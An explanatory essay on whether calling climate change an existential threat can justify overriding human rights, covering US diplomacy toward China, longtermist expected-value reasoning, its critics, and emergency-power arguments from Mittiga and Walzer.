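# Can a climate threat justify overriding human rights? The ethics of existential-risk framing in policy

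## What the question is and where it has come up

Warming endangers lives, homes and food supplies, so many lawyers and campaigners hold that people have a right to government protection from it. But governments also sacrifice some people's rights in pursuit of climate goals, for example by flooding inhabited valleys for hydropower, buying solar panels from places where the authorities force people to work, or staying silent about abuses in a country whose cooperation they need. Officials and activists who defend such choices often call climate change an "existential" threat, which suggests that it is dangerous enough to come before everything else. Philosophers, human-rights lawyers and diplomats disagree about whether it should come before human rights.

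In September 2021 David Westin of Bloomberg asked John Kerry, the US special envoy for climate, "What is the process by which one trades off climate against human rights?" Westin had been asking about solar panels from China and about the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in the western region of Xinjiang. The Chinese authorities had detained large numbers of Uyghurs, and the Biden administration had called their treatment genocide that spring. Kerry replied that life is full of "tough choices". He recalled that Ronald Reagan thought the Soviet Union an evil empire and still met Mikhail Gorbachev at Reykjavik in 1986 to negotiate over nuclear weapons. "First and foremost," Kerry concluded, "this planet must be protected." Kerry's words come from Fox Business' *John Kerry dismisses Biden admin's lack of focus on the Uyghur genocide*, and the lead-in about solar panels comes from an opinion column,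 the Washington Examiner's *John Kerry says we have 'tough choices' between climate change and … genocide*.

The precedent supports Kerry less than it seems to. By Kerry's own account, Reagan called the Soviets out on human rights and also negotiated with them. This suggests a government can do both, but Westin had asked what to do when it has to choose.

Eight months earlier, at a press briefing whose transcript the White House (2021) published, Kerry said of climate change, "It is existential. We use that word too easily". He said the other disputes with Beijing, including intellectual property, market access and the South China Sea, "will never be traded for anything that has to do with climate", and that the two governments had to "compartmentalize".

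Some campaigners outside the administration wanted a clearer order of priorities. In July 2021 more than 40 progressive groups, led by Friends of the Earth US and ActionAid USA, wrote to President Biden and Congress asking for cooperation with China in place of an "antagonistic posture". *45+ Groups Say 'Future of Our Planet Depends on Ending New Cold War'* (Stancil, 2021) quotes the letter at length. The signatories argued that hostile rhetoric damaged the diplomacy needed to cut emissions. They argued that it also fuelled violence against people of East and Southeast Asian descent in the United States, which is itself a human-rights concern. They also said that the United States, responsible for a quarter of all emissions since the Industrial Revolution, was using China as an excuse for its own inaction.

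The letter's signatories did not propose abandoning the Uyghurs. Ward (2021), in *Joe Biden's new Cold War with China will result in climate collapse*, described the letter as a plea to curb confrontation over issues such as Hong Kong and the detention of Uyghurs, but that was the reporter's interpretation. According to Coca, who interviewed Uyghurs and Tibetans in exile for the magazine Foreign Policy, the letter did not mention Xinjiang, Tibet or Hong Kong. The omission offended the exiles. Omer Kanat, director of the Uyghur Human Rights Project, told Coca that the groups "were sacrificing Uyghurs to convince China to come to the table". Pema Doma of Students for a Free Tibet thought that many signatories knew little about the issue, but that the organisations leading the effort knew exactly what they were leaving out.

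Kanat's colleague Greve (2021) made the fuller reply in *Human rights must not be forgotten amid China's empty climate change promises*, arguing largely from consequences. Beijing's past climate promises had come to little, she wrote, so the United States would get nothing in return. Forced labour was endemic in the factories that made about 45 per cent of the world's solar-grade polysilicon, the raw material of most panels, and those factories ran on cheap coal power. Buying their output would therefore harm both human rights and the climate. She called the supposed trade-off a "false choice", a phrase the State Department also used that autumn.

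Beijing did not accept that the subjects were separate. On 1 September 2021 Wang Yi, the Chinese foreign minister, told Kerry by video link that the Americans wanted climate cooperation to be an "oasis" in the relationship, but that an oasis surrounded by deserts would sooner or later turn to desert too (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *Wang Yi Meets with U.S. Special Presidential Envoy for Climate John Kerry*, 2021). Kerry told reporters afterwards that his hosts had complained specifically about American sanctions on their solar industry. He had answered that climate was "not a geostrategic weapon or tool" and had promised only to pass the complaint on. Beijing was therefore objecting to a measure Washington had taken against forced labour, as well as to its tone.

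*Advocates fear US weighing climate vs. human rights on China*, an Associated Press story carried by iNFOnews, reports suspicion but little proof that Washington kept quiet about human rights to secure China's cooperation on climate. Advocates pointed to a White House statement on a call between Biden and Xi Jinping that omitted human rights, and to a forced-labour bill that had stalled in the House. However, Biden's national security adviser raised the Uyghurs with Chinese officials in Switzerland in October. The two governments announced a joint climate declaration in Glasgow that November, but the declaration alone doesn't show whether US silence on human rights helped secure it.

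Most of the people who argued over the choice in 2021 were forecasting how Beijing would behave. Axios' *The China quandary for U.S. climate policy* (2021) collected several of these forecasts. Susan Thornton, a former senior State Department official for East Asia, thought the United States should not "squander" its limited leverage on intractable matters such as human rights. Winston Lord, a former ambassador to Beijing, argued that China would cut emissions for its own reasons, whatever Washington did about the Uyghurs. Danny Russel, who had held Thornton's post under Obama, warned that giving in to ultimatums brings more of them. If Lord and Russel are right, the hard moral question doesn't arise, because staying silent about human rights would gain nothing. Helen Clarkson, head of the Climate Group, came closest to answering Westin. She told the Associated Press that she would not trade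 human rights for emission cuts but that "there is a way to do both", though when asked how, she declined to tell Kerry how to do his job.

In February 2009, reporters asked Hillary Clinton, the new US secretary of state, about human rights as she travelled to Beijing. Clinton (2009), in *Working Toward Change in Perceptions of U.S. Engagement Around the World*, said that Washington would keep pressing the issue, but that the pressing "can't interfere with the global economic crisis, the global climate change crisis", or security. She explained that after more than a decade of such conversations, she knew what Chinese leaders would say about Tibet but not yet what they would say about the climate. She added that she would pursue linking human rights to economic issues if that seemed likely to change Beijing's behaviour.

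Amnesty International said it was "shocked and extremely disappointed", according to PBS NewsHour's *Clinton to Focus on Climate, Security in China* (2009). Human Rights Watch (2009) objected to the premise, arguing that a free press, whistleblowers and critics help to prevent environmental damage, so a government that leaves human rights aside gives up one of its means of protecting the climate. Clinton had listed climate alongside the economy and North Korea, without claiming that survival was at stake. By 2021 that claim had become central to the case. Tobita Chow, whose organisation Justice is Global supported the July letter, said that without cooperation "future generations will have nothing left to 'win'".

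### Four things that "putting rights second" can mean

Kerry, Clinton and the signatories of the July letter were all discussing what one government says about another's abuses. The phrase "putting climate before human rights" also covers at least three other things, and a good reason for one may not justify another.

A government that stays silent about another state's abuses does not itself detain anyone. It neglects a duty to protest or to help, which most people think gives way more easily than the duty not to commit the abuse. A diplomat can defend silence by arguing that protest achieves nothing, as Clinton partly did. A government that is doing the harm cannot use that defence, because the harm does not depend on whether anyone listens to a protest.

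In some cases, the government itself infringes people's rights to cut emissions, for example by evicting a village or clearing a forest community off its land. It then needs a much stronger case, because it must show that harming these particular people is necessary and that they can rightly be made to bear the burden.

People who propose suspending liberties or democracy at home usually argue that free institutions move too slowly. Even proof that one eviction was justified would not support such a suspension, because a government that bans protest or postpones elections restricts everybody and silences the people who would tell it when its climate policy is failing. The Human Rights Watch point about critics and whistleblowers applies especially here.

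A foundation that moves money and attention away from other human-rights work, for example by shifting a grant from prison monitoring to forest protection, does not itself abuse prisoners or evict anyone. Every budget favours some causes over others, so a modest expectation of doing more good may be enough to justify the shift, though it would be a poor justification for an eviction.

Some real decisions fall between these. In March 2025 the British government had its MPs vote down an amendment that would have barred solar panels made with forced labour from projects funded by Great British Energy, the national energy company. A month later Ed Miliband, the energy secretary, gave way and promised a ban. A government that buys such panels does more than keep silent about the abuse, because it pays the people who profit from it, but it does not force anyone to work. Stacey (2025), in *Ed Miliband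 bows to pressure with ban on solar panels linked to Chinese slavery*, noted that the ban could make reaching net zero more expensive. An industry statement in Electrical Review's *Amendment shuts the door on forced-labour components for Great British Energy* predicted no slowdown. If the industry is right, protecting the climate never required the sacrifice that the government had been defending.

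### The terms

"Existential" has two meanings in this debate, and speakers switch between them. McLaughlin (2024), in *Existential Risk, Climate Change, and Nonideal Justice*, takes an existential risk to be a risk of something that threatens human extinction. The argument for overriding rights depends most on this narrow sense, and "existential risk" has that meaning from here on. McLaughlin also records a wider use, in which the threat may be to a person, a community, a state or a culture. Settler colonialism, for example, was an existential threat to many indigenous peoples in this wider sense. Some speakers use the word more loosely. Gina McCarthy counted climate as one of four "existential crises" gripping the nation just before her colleague Kerry complained, at the same briefing, that people use the word too easily.

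The difference matters because the two senses of "existential" can conflict. A dam might make human extinction very slightly less likely but destroy the only valley where a small people keeps its language and shrines. Supporters and opponents of the dam could then both call their cause existential, so using the word would not settle whether to build it.

A human right is a claim every person has to certain protections, which others, above all states, must respect. Any act against a right is an infringement, and an infringement without a justification is a violation. The question is whether a climate threat can justify an act that would otherwise violate people's rights, so that it only infringes them. Even then, the people harmed may have a claim to compensation, or at least to an explanation.

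### The dam programme

Suppose that a government plans to build hydropower dams, and that to do so it will remove 100,000 people from their homes without their consent. The dams will replace coal plants and so avoid 250 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions. The plan's defenders claim that this will lower the probability of human extinction by one in a million. Eight billion people are alive today, and suppose that 10 trillion more will live in the future if humanity survives.

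Simple arithmetic shows why they are so interested in the future. Counting only people now alive, the programme saves one millionth of 8 billion lives on average, or 8,000, and evicts 100,000 people, more than twelve for each life saved. If future people count equally, and a life that never begins counts as a loss, the programme gains one millionth of 10 trillion future lives on average, or 10 million, which is a hundred for each person it evicts.

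A writer for Coda Story describes a similar case in Tibet, where officials arrested over 1,000 Tibetans after demonstrations against a planned hydropower dam in Dege, and the large international environmental groups said almost nothing afterwards. The case raises questions about the dam itself, the arrests, and outsiders' choice of whether to speak out.

### The argument in five steps

Defenders of the programme seldom set out their whole case. In full it would run like this:

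1. Climate change threatens human extinction.
2. Future people count morally, so extinction would be a far greater loss than the deaths of everyone now alive.
3. Stakes of that size outweigh the rights of the people whom a protective measure harms.
4. This measure would lower the risk.
5. No less harmful measure would lower it as much.

Therefore the government may go ahead, and the evictions infringe rights but do not violate them. A diplomat who wanted to keep quiet about Xinjiang could use the same argument, with silence as the measure. The claim that the measure lowers the risk would then have two parts, that silence changes Beijing's emissions and that this change affects the chance of extinction. Lord and Russel attacked the first part.

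Four positions on the argument recur in philosophy, law and politics, and they part company at different places.

Some philosophers hold that large enough future stakes outweigh present rights. Many of them are longtermists, who regard making the far future go well as a key moral priority, or strong longtermists, who regard it as the key one. Yet several prominent longtermists, including Toby Ord and William MacAskill, deny that climate change is likely to threaten extinction directly. McLaughlin distrusts their confidence, because warming might do the most harm indirectly, through war or the collapse of several social systems together. Even so, longtermism is an awkward basis for defending the dams, because the writers who put the most weight on the future often doubt that climate change is an existential threat.

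A second group puts survival before rights in an emergency. Their argument doesn't need to appeal to future people, because the lives and the state they want to save already exist. They may also use "existential threat" to mean a threat to a nation's survival, and that claim is far easier to support for a low-lying island than a claim of human extinction. For them, the argument usually depends on whether the measure works and whether a milder one would be enough.

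Others hold that rights limit what may be done to protect future people. They can accept that the danger is real and that future people matter morally, and still deny that saving 10 million future lives justifies removing 100,000 villagers by force. Many of them would allow an exception if the harm to be averted were vast and close to certain.

The fourth position treats climate protection as itself a human-rights duty. Its holders object that the argument sets rights against survival, even though the people endangered by floods and heat have rights too. They object most strongly to the claim that no less harmful measure would work. A government that evicts villagers to protect people on a distant coast would have to explain why it could not build wind farms, choose another valley, or ask for the villagers' consent.

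## The view that large enough future stakes outweigh present rights

The case for building the dams starts with how bad extinction would be. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to say that the difference between peace and the 99 per cent war is greater than the difference between the two wars. Parfit thought the opposite, because the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and civilisation is only a few thousand years old, so killing the last survivors would also prevent nearly all of human history from happening.

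On the dam programme's population figures, a war that killed 99 per cent of 8 billion people would take about 7.9 billion lives. Killing the other 80 million would also prevent 10 trillion later lives, assuming the survivors would otherwise have rebuilt. The last 1 per cent of deaths would therefore account for over a thousand times as many lost lives as the first 99 per cent. This count treats a life that never begins as a loss, which many philosophers deny. Parfit was also only ranking outcomes, and nobody in his example has to wrong anyone to stop the war. A reader can accept the ranking and still think that a government may not evict villagers to make the worst outcome slightly less likely.

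### The formula

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, quotes Parfit's example and puts figures on it. If a billion people can live sustainably on Earth for a billion years, at least 10 quadrillion human lives could still be to come. The worth of a protective measure is then a matter of multiplication:

*expected lives saved = cut in the probability of extinction × lives at stake*

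Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose ten quadrillion future lives are at stake, and a measure lowers the risk of losing them by one millionth of one percentage point, or one in 100 million. The measure's expected value is ten quadrillion divided by 100 million, or 100 million lives, though it will almost certainly make no difference.

Bostrom also gives a far larger estimate of 10⁵² future lives, which includes minds running on computers. The forum post *help me understand this expected value calculation* describes a failed attempt to reproduce his sum. Bostrom's inputs give 10³⁰ expected lives, but the paper's wording gives 10²⁰, which is ten billion times too low. The error does not affect his conclusion, because both figures far exceed the number of people alive.

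Bostrom draws a rule of thumb from these sums, called "maxipok": maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. His definition of existential catastrophe includes both extinction and futures in which humanity survives but permanently loses most of what it could have achieved, for example under a regime that can never be overthrown.

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, make the fuller case for putting the far future first. They compare ways to spend $100. Malaria bednets save a life for about $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives. They then estimate what $100 would do against asteroids, pandemics and dangerous artificial intelligence, using several guesses at the number of future people. On their main guess, a trillion trillion, all three do far better than bednets. On their most cautious guess, 100 trillion,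 further asteroid detection and pandemic preparation both do worse than bednets. Only work on AI does better, and they concede that they have no hard quantitative evidence for their estimate of its effect.

The main guess at the expected number of future people is so high because averages respond much more to large possibilities than to small ones. An even chance that no future people will exist only halves the expected number. But if someone expects 10 billion people per century for a million years, adding a 1 per cent chance of a trillion per century for 100 million years multiplies the expected number by about 100.

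The same formula gives very different results for the dam programme depending on who is counted and how long humanity is assumed to last, even though the claimed cut in risk is one in a million in each case.

| Lives at stake | Number | Expected lives saved by the dams |
|---|---|---|
| People now alive | 8 billion | 8,000 |
| Future people, if every century carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction | about 1 trillion | 1 million |
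| Future people in the running example | 10 trillion | 10 million |
| Greaves and MacAskill, most cautious guess | 100 trillion | 100 million |
| Bostrom, life on Earth only | 10 quadrillion | 10 billion |
| Greaves and MacAskill, main guess | 1 trillion trillion | 1 million trillion |

The running example's 10 trillion future lives is a modest figure by these standards. Greaves and MacAskill's lowest benchmark for the length of the human future is 87,000 years, which gives 8.7 trillion lives at 10 billion a century. On Bostrom's figure for life on Earth alone, the programme would be worth more lives than there are people alive today.

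With the largest estimates of future lives, the size of the cut in risk also hardly matters. If a trillion trillion lives are at stake, a cut of one in ten quintillion would be worth 100,000 lives, one for each person evicted. Nobody could measure a change that small or show that the dams had failed to produce it. Officials could then defend almost any project by describing some way it might help humanity survive.

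The formula is also only one way to choose under uncertainty. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew accepts for the sake of argument longtermists' values and their consequentialism, the view that only outcomes make acts right or wrong, but argues that they should use a decision rule that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes. Because a long future might be miserable, such a rule does not favour longtermist projects and sometimes favours hastening extinction. Pettigrew leaves open whether this discredits longtermists' values or merely follows from them. Greaves and MacAskill think their case for longtermism survives several kinds of risk aversion, but they consider its reliance on tiny probabilities one of its weakest points.

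MacAskill has since rejected maxipok. In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue that even a strong longtermist has many options that rival cutting existential risk in expected value. They explain in *Against Maxipok* that the rule assumes nearly all futures are either very good or close to worthless. If they are right, a government's efforts to lower extinction risk don't automatically take priority, because it might do as much for the future by improving it in other ways. That weakens the case for these dams, but it doesn't change the principle of weighing present people against future ones. It also lets people defend more projects by appeal to vast numbers of future people.

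### What its defenders say about rights

None of these writers proposes evicting anyone. Bostrom says that maxipok is "not a principle of absolute validity", because people have moral ends other than preventing catastrophe. He intends the rule for people deciding where altruism will do the most good. He also warns that institutions could exploit speculative talk of risk to excuse aggression, oppressive security agencies and curbs on civil liberties, and that this could easily raise the risk of catastrophe. That warning applies well to a government that wants to suspend elections in the name of survival. It applies less well to evicting the villagers, because a government can flood one valley without making catastrophe more likely anywhere.

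Greaves and MacAskill separate the claim that an outcome is best from the claim that people ought to bring it about. Their argument for the second claim runs as follows:

1. When the stakes are very high, no serious side constraints apply and the personal cost is comparatively minor, one ought to choose an option that is close to the best.
2. The most important decisions people face today meet those conditions.
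3. So in those decisions one ought to choose an option that is close to the best.

A side constraint is a moral limit on what anyone may do to people, even to bring about a better outcome. The argument is meant for decisions about how a society or a donor spends money and which career a person takes up, and nobody needs to violate a side constraint to make those choices well. If forced eviction breaches a serious constraint, the first premise doesn't cover the dam programme, and the argument doesn't support building it.

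Much then depends on the word "serious", which Greaves and MacAskill do not define. They mention torture as something that may always be wrong and, at the other extreme, Kant's refusal to allow a lie even to save a friend's life, which most people find absurd. Forced eviction lies between these. Many governments take land by compulsory purchase for roads and railways, and many people accept this if the owners receive fair compensation. Greaves and MacAskill also cite Thomas Nagel's observation that public morality tends to be more consequentialist than private morality, and suggest that higher stakes partly explain it. A minister could use these points to argue that moving 100,000 people with compensation breaches only a minor constraint, which very high stakes override. Opponents would answer that taking a field for a road is very different from destroying a whole valley's communities.

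A footnote in "The Case for Strong Longtermism" considers whether the view could justify atrocities, using the French Revolution as an example. The paper argues that strong longtermism would not justify the guillotine even if the Revolution helped make the world more liberal and democratic, for two reasons. First, when a constraint is this serious, a near-absolute ban becomes much more plausible, and a better expected outcome is not enough to override it. Second, in almost all cases another option does a similar amount of long-term good without the violation. The paper says France, for instance, could have become a liberal democracy without the Terror.

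Ord and MacAskill take similar positions in their books for general readers. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord tells people worried about extinction never to treat the importance of the cause as a licence to do whatever it takes. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill argues that calculations that seem to justify harm for good consequences are almost never correct in practice, and that doing harm is plausibly wrong even when it produces the best outcome.

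### Do the limits follow from the theory?

The near-absolute ban on serious violations is a moral belief separate from the formula, and a longtermist may hold or reject it. The formula has no term for rights and counts an eviction only as a loss of well-being. Mogensen (2019), in *Staking Our Future*, argues more generally that if there are side constraints, the fact that an act would be best does not entail that one ought to do it. Mogensen also rejects the principle that constraints become insignificant when the stakes are high. The ban is therefore a real limit for longtermists who believe in rights, but not for those who judge acts only by their outcomes.

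The claim that a harmless alternative nearly always exists fits the theory, since someone trying to do the most good has every reason to look for one. For example, Greaves and MacAskill estimated in 2021 that $1 billion spent carefully on AI safety would cut existential risk by at least one in 100,000. That is ten times the cut claimed for the dams, without evicting anyone. Anyone who trusts that estimate and is choosing how to spend a budget should drop the dams.

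But "a similar amount" of good is not enough for someone who only adds up lives. Suppose wind farms would deliver 99 per cent of the dams' cut in extinction risk without evicting anyone. The missing 1 per cent is worth 100,000 expected lives, or one for every person the dams would evict, so the dams score higher on the formula if an eviction is less bad than a death. On the cautious guess of 100 trillion future lives, the missing 1 per cent is worth a million expected lives. An alternative therefore protects the villagers reliably only if it cuts the risk at least as much as the dams, or if people give rights some weight of their own. Otherwise the villagers' safety depends on estimates that nobody can check to within 1 per cent.

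Some philosophers object to adding up benefits across people. On non-aggregative views, many small benefits to separate people do not combine to outweigh a large harm to one person. For example, a villager might be certain to lose a home under a policy that gives each possible future person a one-in-a-million chance of living. Heikkinen argues that strong longtermism is incompatible with a range of such views, so its defenders have to refute them.

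Greaves and MacAskill reply that if we refused to add up small benefits, we would have to deny some plain duties. Fighting for Britain in the Second World War improved any particular stranger's prospects only minutely, as does cutting one's carbon emissions today, yet at least some such acts are required. The reply has some force, particularly for climate policy, where each tonne of carbon makes a tiny difference to any one person. However, they acknowledge in a note that none of their examples involves giving up the chance to save many identified people. Their examples also involve taking on a burden oneself, whereas the dam programme imposes the burden on identifiable villagers who have refused it.

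### The charge that the view licenses atrocity

In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, Crary (2023) argues that, on longtermist reasoning, if trillions of lives depend on avoiding extinction, then cutting the risk by a fraction of a percentage point would be important enough to "justify almost any means", including steps that kill millions in the near term. She accepts that not all longtermists contemplate violence and that some oppose it, but argues that even those who oppose it offer "frighteningly few safeguards".

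Crary's deeper objection is to the standpoint from which longtermists calculate. They try to judge well-being impartially, from no particular point of view, and she thinks this hides the history that makes an act unjust. In the dam example, the figure of 100,000 stays the same whether the state chose the valley for its rock and rainfall or because the people there belong to a minority that cannot vote. A longtermist could count the resentment and the damage to trust as further harms, but many people would say that this still leaves out the injustice.

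Torres, a philosopher and former visiting scholar at a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, makes a harsher charge in Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"* (2021). Torres imagines Greaves and MacAskill choosing between two buttons, one that saves a million living people and one that very slightly raises the chance that 100 trillion unborn people will come to exist. On the assumptions behind their calculation, Torres says, they would have to flip a coin. Torres also says that longtermism contains "all the ingredients necessary for a genocidal catastrophe", and that people who believe the stakes are this high may be willing to use extraordinary means against anyone in their way.

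The button example shows how strange the calculation is, but pressing either button harms nobody. The choice is about whom to help, like a foundation's choice between two grants. Greaves and MacAskill could accept the coin flip and still refuse to kill one person. Torres's argument also needs the premise that someone who ranks outcomes this way will remove people who obstruct the better one. The example is no evidence for that prediction about behaviour.

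Longtermists have answered that Torres misrepresents them. Balwit, in *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, points out that Torres quotes Bostrom as making the reduction of existential risk priority "number one, two, three and four" but omits the opening words "for standard utilitarians". Bostrom was working out what utilitarians should think and is not a consequentialist. Torres also quotes Bostrom's remark that the collapse of civilisation would be "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind", but leaves out the next sentence, which suggests regarding both collapse and extinction as "unimaginably bad". These corrections are fair to Bostrom, but they matter less for the dams, because a government can use the calculation without the caveats.

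Balwit also responds to the prediction about behaviour. In her experience, longtermists are unusually careful people who give to charity and often avoid meat because of animal suffering. Many also doubt that any one moral theory is right, which discourages extreme acts. She admits, however, that utopian ideologies have led to some of the gravest atrocities in recent history, and that it is an open question whether longtermism is more susceptible to this than others. The good character of present supporters is weak evidence of how officials who might adopt the argument later would behave, and not all supporters have behaved well. Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange FTX had been one of the movement's largest funders before it collapsed in November 2022, was found guilty of fraud a year later. His case counts against relying on character as a safeguard, though it does not show that concern for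 the future caused the fraud.

Belfield, another existential-risk researcher, gives a more general answer in *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'* (2021). Torres had argued that longtermists would have to be willing to destroy Germany with nuclear weapons if that would prevent extinction. Belfield replies that this is a classic objection to every form of consequentialism, and that other ethical views also permit terrible acts in sufficiently contrived cases. He adds that longtermism does not have to rest on utilitarianism, since someone can want to protect the future out of duty to past generations. Belfield also thinks some of the alarming policies would not achieve their purpose. Mass surveillance of individuals, for example, would do little for survival, since states and large companies have created most of the danger.

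Any theory on which large enough numbers outweigh a right can end up permitting something terrible, but longtermism makes the numbers much larger, which changes what the theory permits in ordinary cases. A utilitarian who counted only the living might well refuse to build the dams. Counting future people multiplies the expected lives saved by 1,250, so a routine energy plan and a one-in-a-million estimate can be enough to permit something terrible that would otherwise require a contrived emergency. Belfield is right that people can care about the future for non-utilitarian reasons, but a duty to one's ancestors does not yield the 10 million expected lives that the programme's defenders need.

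The essay *A Harmful Idea* answers the same reply with two cases. Joey hides a nuclear bomb in Manhattan, set to kill a million people in 1,000 years. Suzy invents a technology that prevents a million people from ever being born. Many moral theories would allow harming Joey to stop the bomb. Only a theory that counts the never-born as losses also supports harming Suzy, who kills nobody. Most of the 10 million lives credited to the dams are like those Suzy prevents, because extinction would stop them from beginning.

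Someone who rejects the total view, on which extra good lives make the world better, can still conclude that future stakes outweigh a present right. Vast numbers of future people may suffer terribly if nobody acts, and that much suffering can seem enough to outweigh the right even to someone who cares only about preventing suffering.

Defenders of the view can also point out that people who believe in rights accept some coercion. Most of them allow force against an attacker, in defence of oneself or others, and many hold that this violates no right. A government might extend the idea to future victims and forcibly close a coal plant whose owner knows what its emissions will do. The owner is at least helping to cause the harm, but the villagers threaten nobody. The government wants to remove them only because their homes stand where the water will go.

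## The view that survival comes before rights in an emergency

Governments can also defend harsh climate measures without appealing to future generations. A minister can argue that citizens alive today are in danger, that a government's first job is to keep them safe, and that rights that stand in the way must be limited until the danger passes. Most people accept some version of this argument in wartime, and many accepted it in 2020, when democratic governments banned gatherings, closed borders and postponed elections to slow COVID-19.

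In the 1970s two American writers extended the thought to the environment. The economist Robert Heilbroner and the political scientist William Ophuls feared that voters would never choose the restraint needed to deal with pollution and scarce resources, and that people might have to accept authoritarian rule in order to survive. Mittiga (2021) returned to the question in *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change*, an article in the American Political Science Review about when authoritarian climate government would be legitimate. The article does not address whether such governments cut emissions faster. Mittiga uses "authoritarian" to mean government that restricts rights, bypasses democratic procedures and concentrates power in the executive.

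### Safety first: Mittiga's argument

Mittiga divides legitimacy in two. A government has foundational legitimacy if it keeps its people safe: it secures food, water and shelter, prevents avoidable catastrophes, brings relief after disasters and repels invaders. It has contingent legitimacy if it uses its power in ways that the people subject to it can accept. In today's liberal democracies, most people take this to mean elections, consent and individual rights. The argument then runs as follows:

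1. No government is legitimate unless it can keep its people safe, now and in the future.
2. Whatever else legitimacy requires, such as democracy and individual rights, varies with time, place and circumstances.
3. When the two conflict in an emergency, safety has priority, because rights and democracy cannot last long without it.
4. Climate change endangers safety gravely enough to count as such an emergency, or soon will.
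5. So if democratic procedures or individual rights prevent effective climate action, a government may suspend them, and legitimacy may even require it to.

Mittiga takes the first step from Thomas Hobbes and, more closely, from the philosopher Bernard Williams, who called order and protection the "first" question of politics because a society must solve it before any other. For the second step he points to history, when kings claimed the right to rule by descent, which the seventeenth-century writer Robert Filmer traced back to Adam. Standards for legitimate rule also loosen in a crisis. Abraham Lincoln suspended habeas corpus, the right to have a court review one's detention, during the American Civil War, and people seldom conclude from such measures that a government has lost its right to rule.

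Defenders of human rights will object to the second step. Standards of legitimacy have changed, but people once accepted slavery too, and they were wrong. If a human right is a claim that every person has, a society cannot cancel it by deciding that its loss is acceptable. Mittiga thinks this reply depends on a flattering view of history, in which recent generations happened to discover the universal truth about government.

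For the third step, Mittiga argues that nobody can live well without living, and that there can be "no democracy of desolation". This is a good reason to prevent collapse, but a weaker reason to put every gain in safety before rights, because a country can become much more dangerous and still hold elections and run courts. Mittiga also considers people who would rather die than lose their liberty, as the American revolutionary Patrick Henry said he would in 1775, and replies that Henry was protesting against oppression in ordinary conditions. But someone could feel the same way in a real emergency, and Mittiga does not answer that objection separately.

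To support the fourth step, Mittiga describes two emergencies. The emergency of effects is harm that has begun or is coming, such as drought, failed harvests, lethal heat and displacement. The emergency of action is the lack of time to prevent worse harm. Mittiga says that an even chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C requires an 80 per cent cut in global emissions by 2030. That figure is too high. The UN climate panel's 2018 report on 1.5°C found that carbon dioxide emissions would have to fall to about 45 per cent below 2010 levels by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050. Even this smaller cut went far beyond what governments had pledged.

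A government that accepted this conclusion could, in Mittiga's examples, restrict meat, censor climate denial, close or nationalise energy and farming companies, and bar candidates who have a history of denial or ties to polluting industries. He also suggests institutions that could overturn referendums that rejected carbon taxes. He considers a democracy that neglects the climate illegitimate, but he does not think a fully authoritarian state such as China becomes legitimate by cutting emissions, at least while people can still keep some democratic institutions going. He adds that this might change in some decades if only the complete abandonment of liberal democracy could prevent collapse.

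Mittiga calls the argument a "warning" and denies that it endorses authoritarianism. He says people who dislike the conclusion should prevent emergencies that only authoritarian power can solve, and that governments should act within democratic limits if they can do so effectively. But he also says that climate change may already be such an emergency and that it may be too late for prevention. A minister who believes both claims has a reason to start suspending rights now.

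### Limits on emergency power

Mittiga suggests three limits on emergency power, adapted from writing on just war and political violence. A measure must be necessary, meaning that no other viable option would meet the crisis at the speed and scale required. It must have a reasonable chance of overcoming the crisis. And a government may use emergency power only as far as the crisis requires, and only in the areas of life that bear on it.

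The dam programme is hard to justify within these limits. The government would have to show that it could not avoid the forced evictions by building wind farms, using another valley or negotiating resettlement. A one-in-a-million cut in extinction risk is also far from a reasonable chance of overcoming the crisis. The government could answer that no single project would pass such a test, but that the dams belong to a national plan that might. It would then have to show that the plan would fail without these particular dams, which again means ruling out the alternatives.

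Mittiga's order of priority also helps the government less than it seems. Foundational legitimacy includes ensuring access to food, water and shelter, and eviction can deprive 100,000 citizens of all three. Unless the government houses and feeds the villagers first, it is trading some citizens' safety for that of others, and a rule that puts safety before rights cannot settle whose safety comes first. Most governments also cannot make their people safe from warming by cutting emissions at home, because the danger depends mainly on what other countries emit. Sea walls and cooled shelters might protect their citizens more than those cuts would.

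Somebody also has to decide when an emergency exists and when it is over. Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who later joined the Nazi party, defined the sovereign as whoever decides on the exception, and thought that liberal democracies had nobody who could make that decision. Mittiga answers that nearly every modern state, including democracies, already has emergency laws. He describes safeguards, such as the Roman Senate's regular review of a dictator's powers and the modern practice of defining in advance what counts as a serious threat. He leaves open who would apply such a standard to climate change, where the government, its scientists and its voters may disagree.

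### Walzer's supreme emergency

Walzer (1977), in *Just and Unjust Wars*, argues that a country may deliberately kill civilians to avoid defeat only in a "supreme emergency", when the danger is both imminent and of an extreme kind. A threat that is "close but not serious" or "serious but not close" does not qualify.

On Walzer's account, Britain met both conditions between the summer of 1940 and the summer of 1942. A Nazi victory would have been an immeasurable evil, it looked close, and Britain's only means of striking at Germany was a bomber force that could hit nothing smaller than a city. After the Soviet Union and the United States entered the war, there were other ways to win, so the justification lapsed, but the bombing continued. The whole campaign killed some 300,000 Germans, and Walzer says most of the civilians among them died after the emergency had passed. He thinks even the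 leaders who bombed cities during the emergency committed a crime and ought to acknowledge it.

Climate change could plausibly meet Walzer's condition about the kind of danger. He is inclined to count the enslavement or extermination of a single nation, "though not without hesitation and worry". On that view, a government would not have to prove a risk of human extinction. The loss of an island state comes close to meeting the condition, although its people might survive elsewhere. Deaths from heat and hunger, spread over many countries and decades, fit it less easily, even if the total is enormous.

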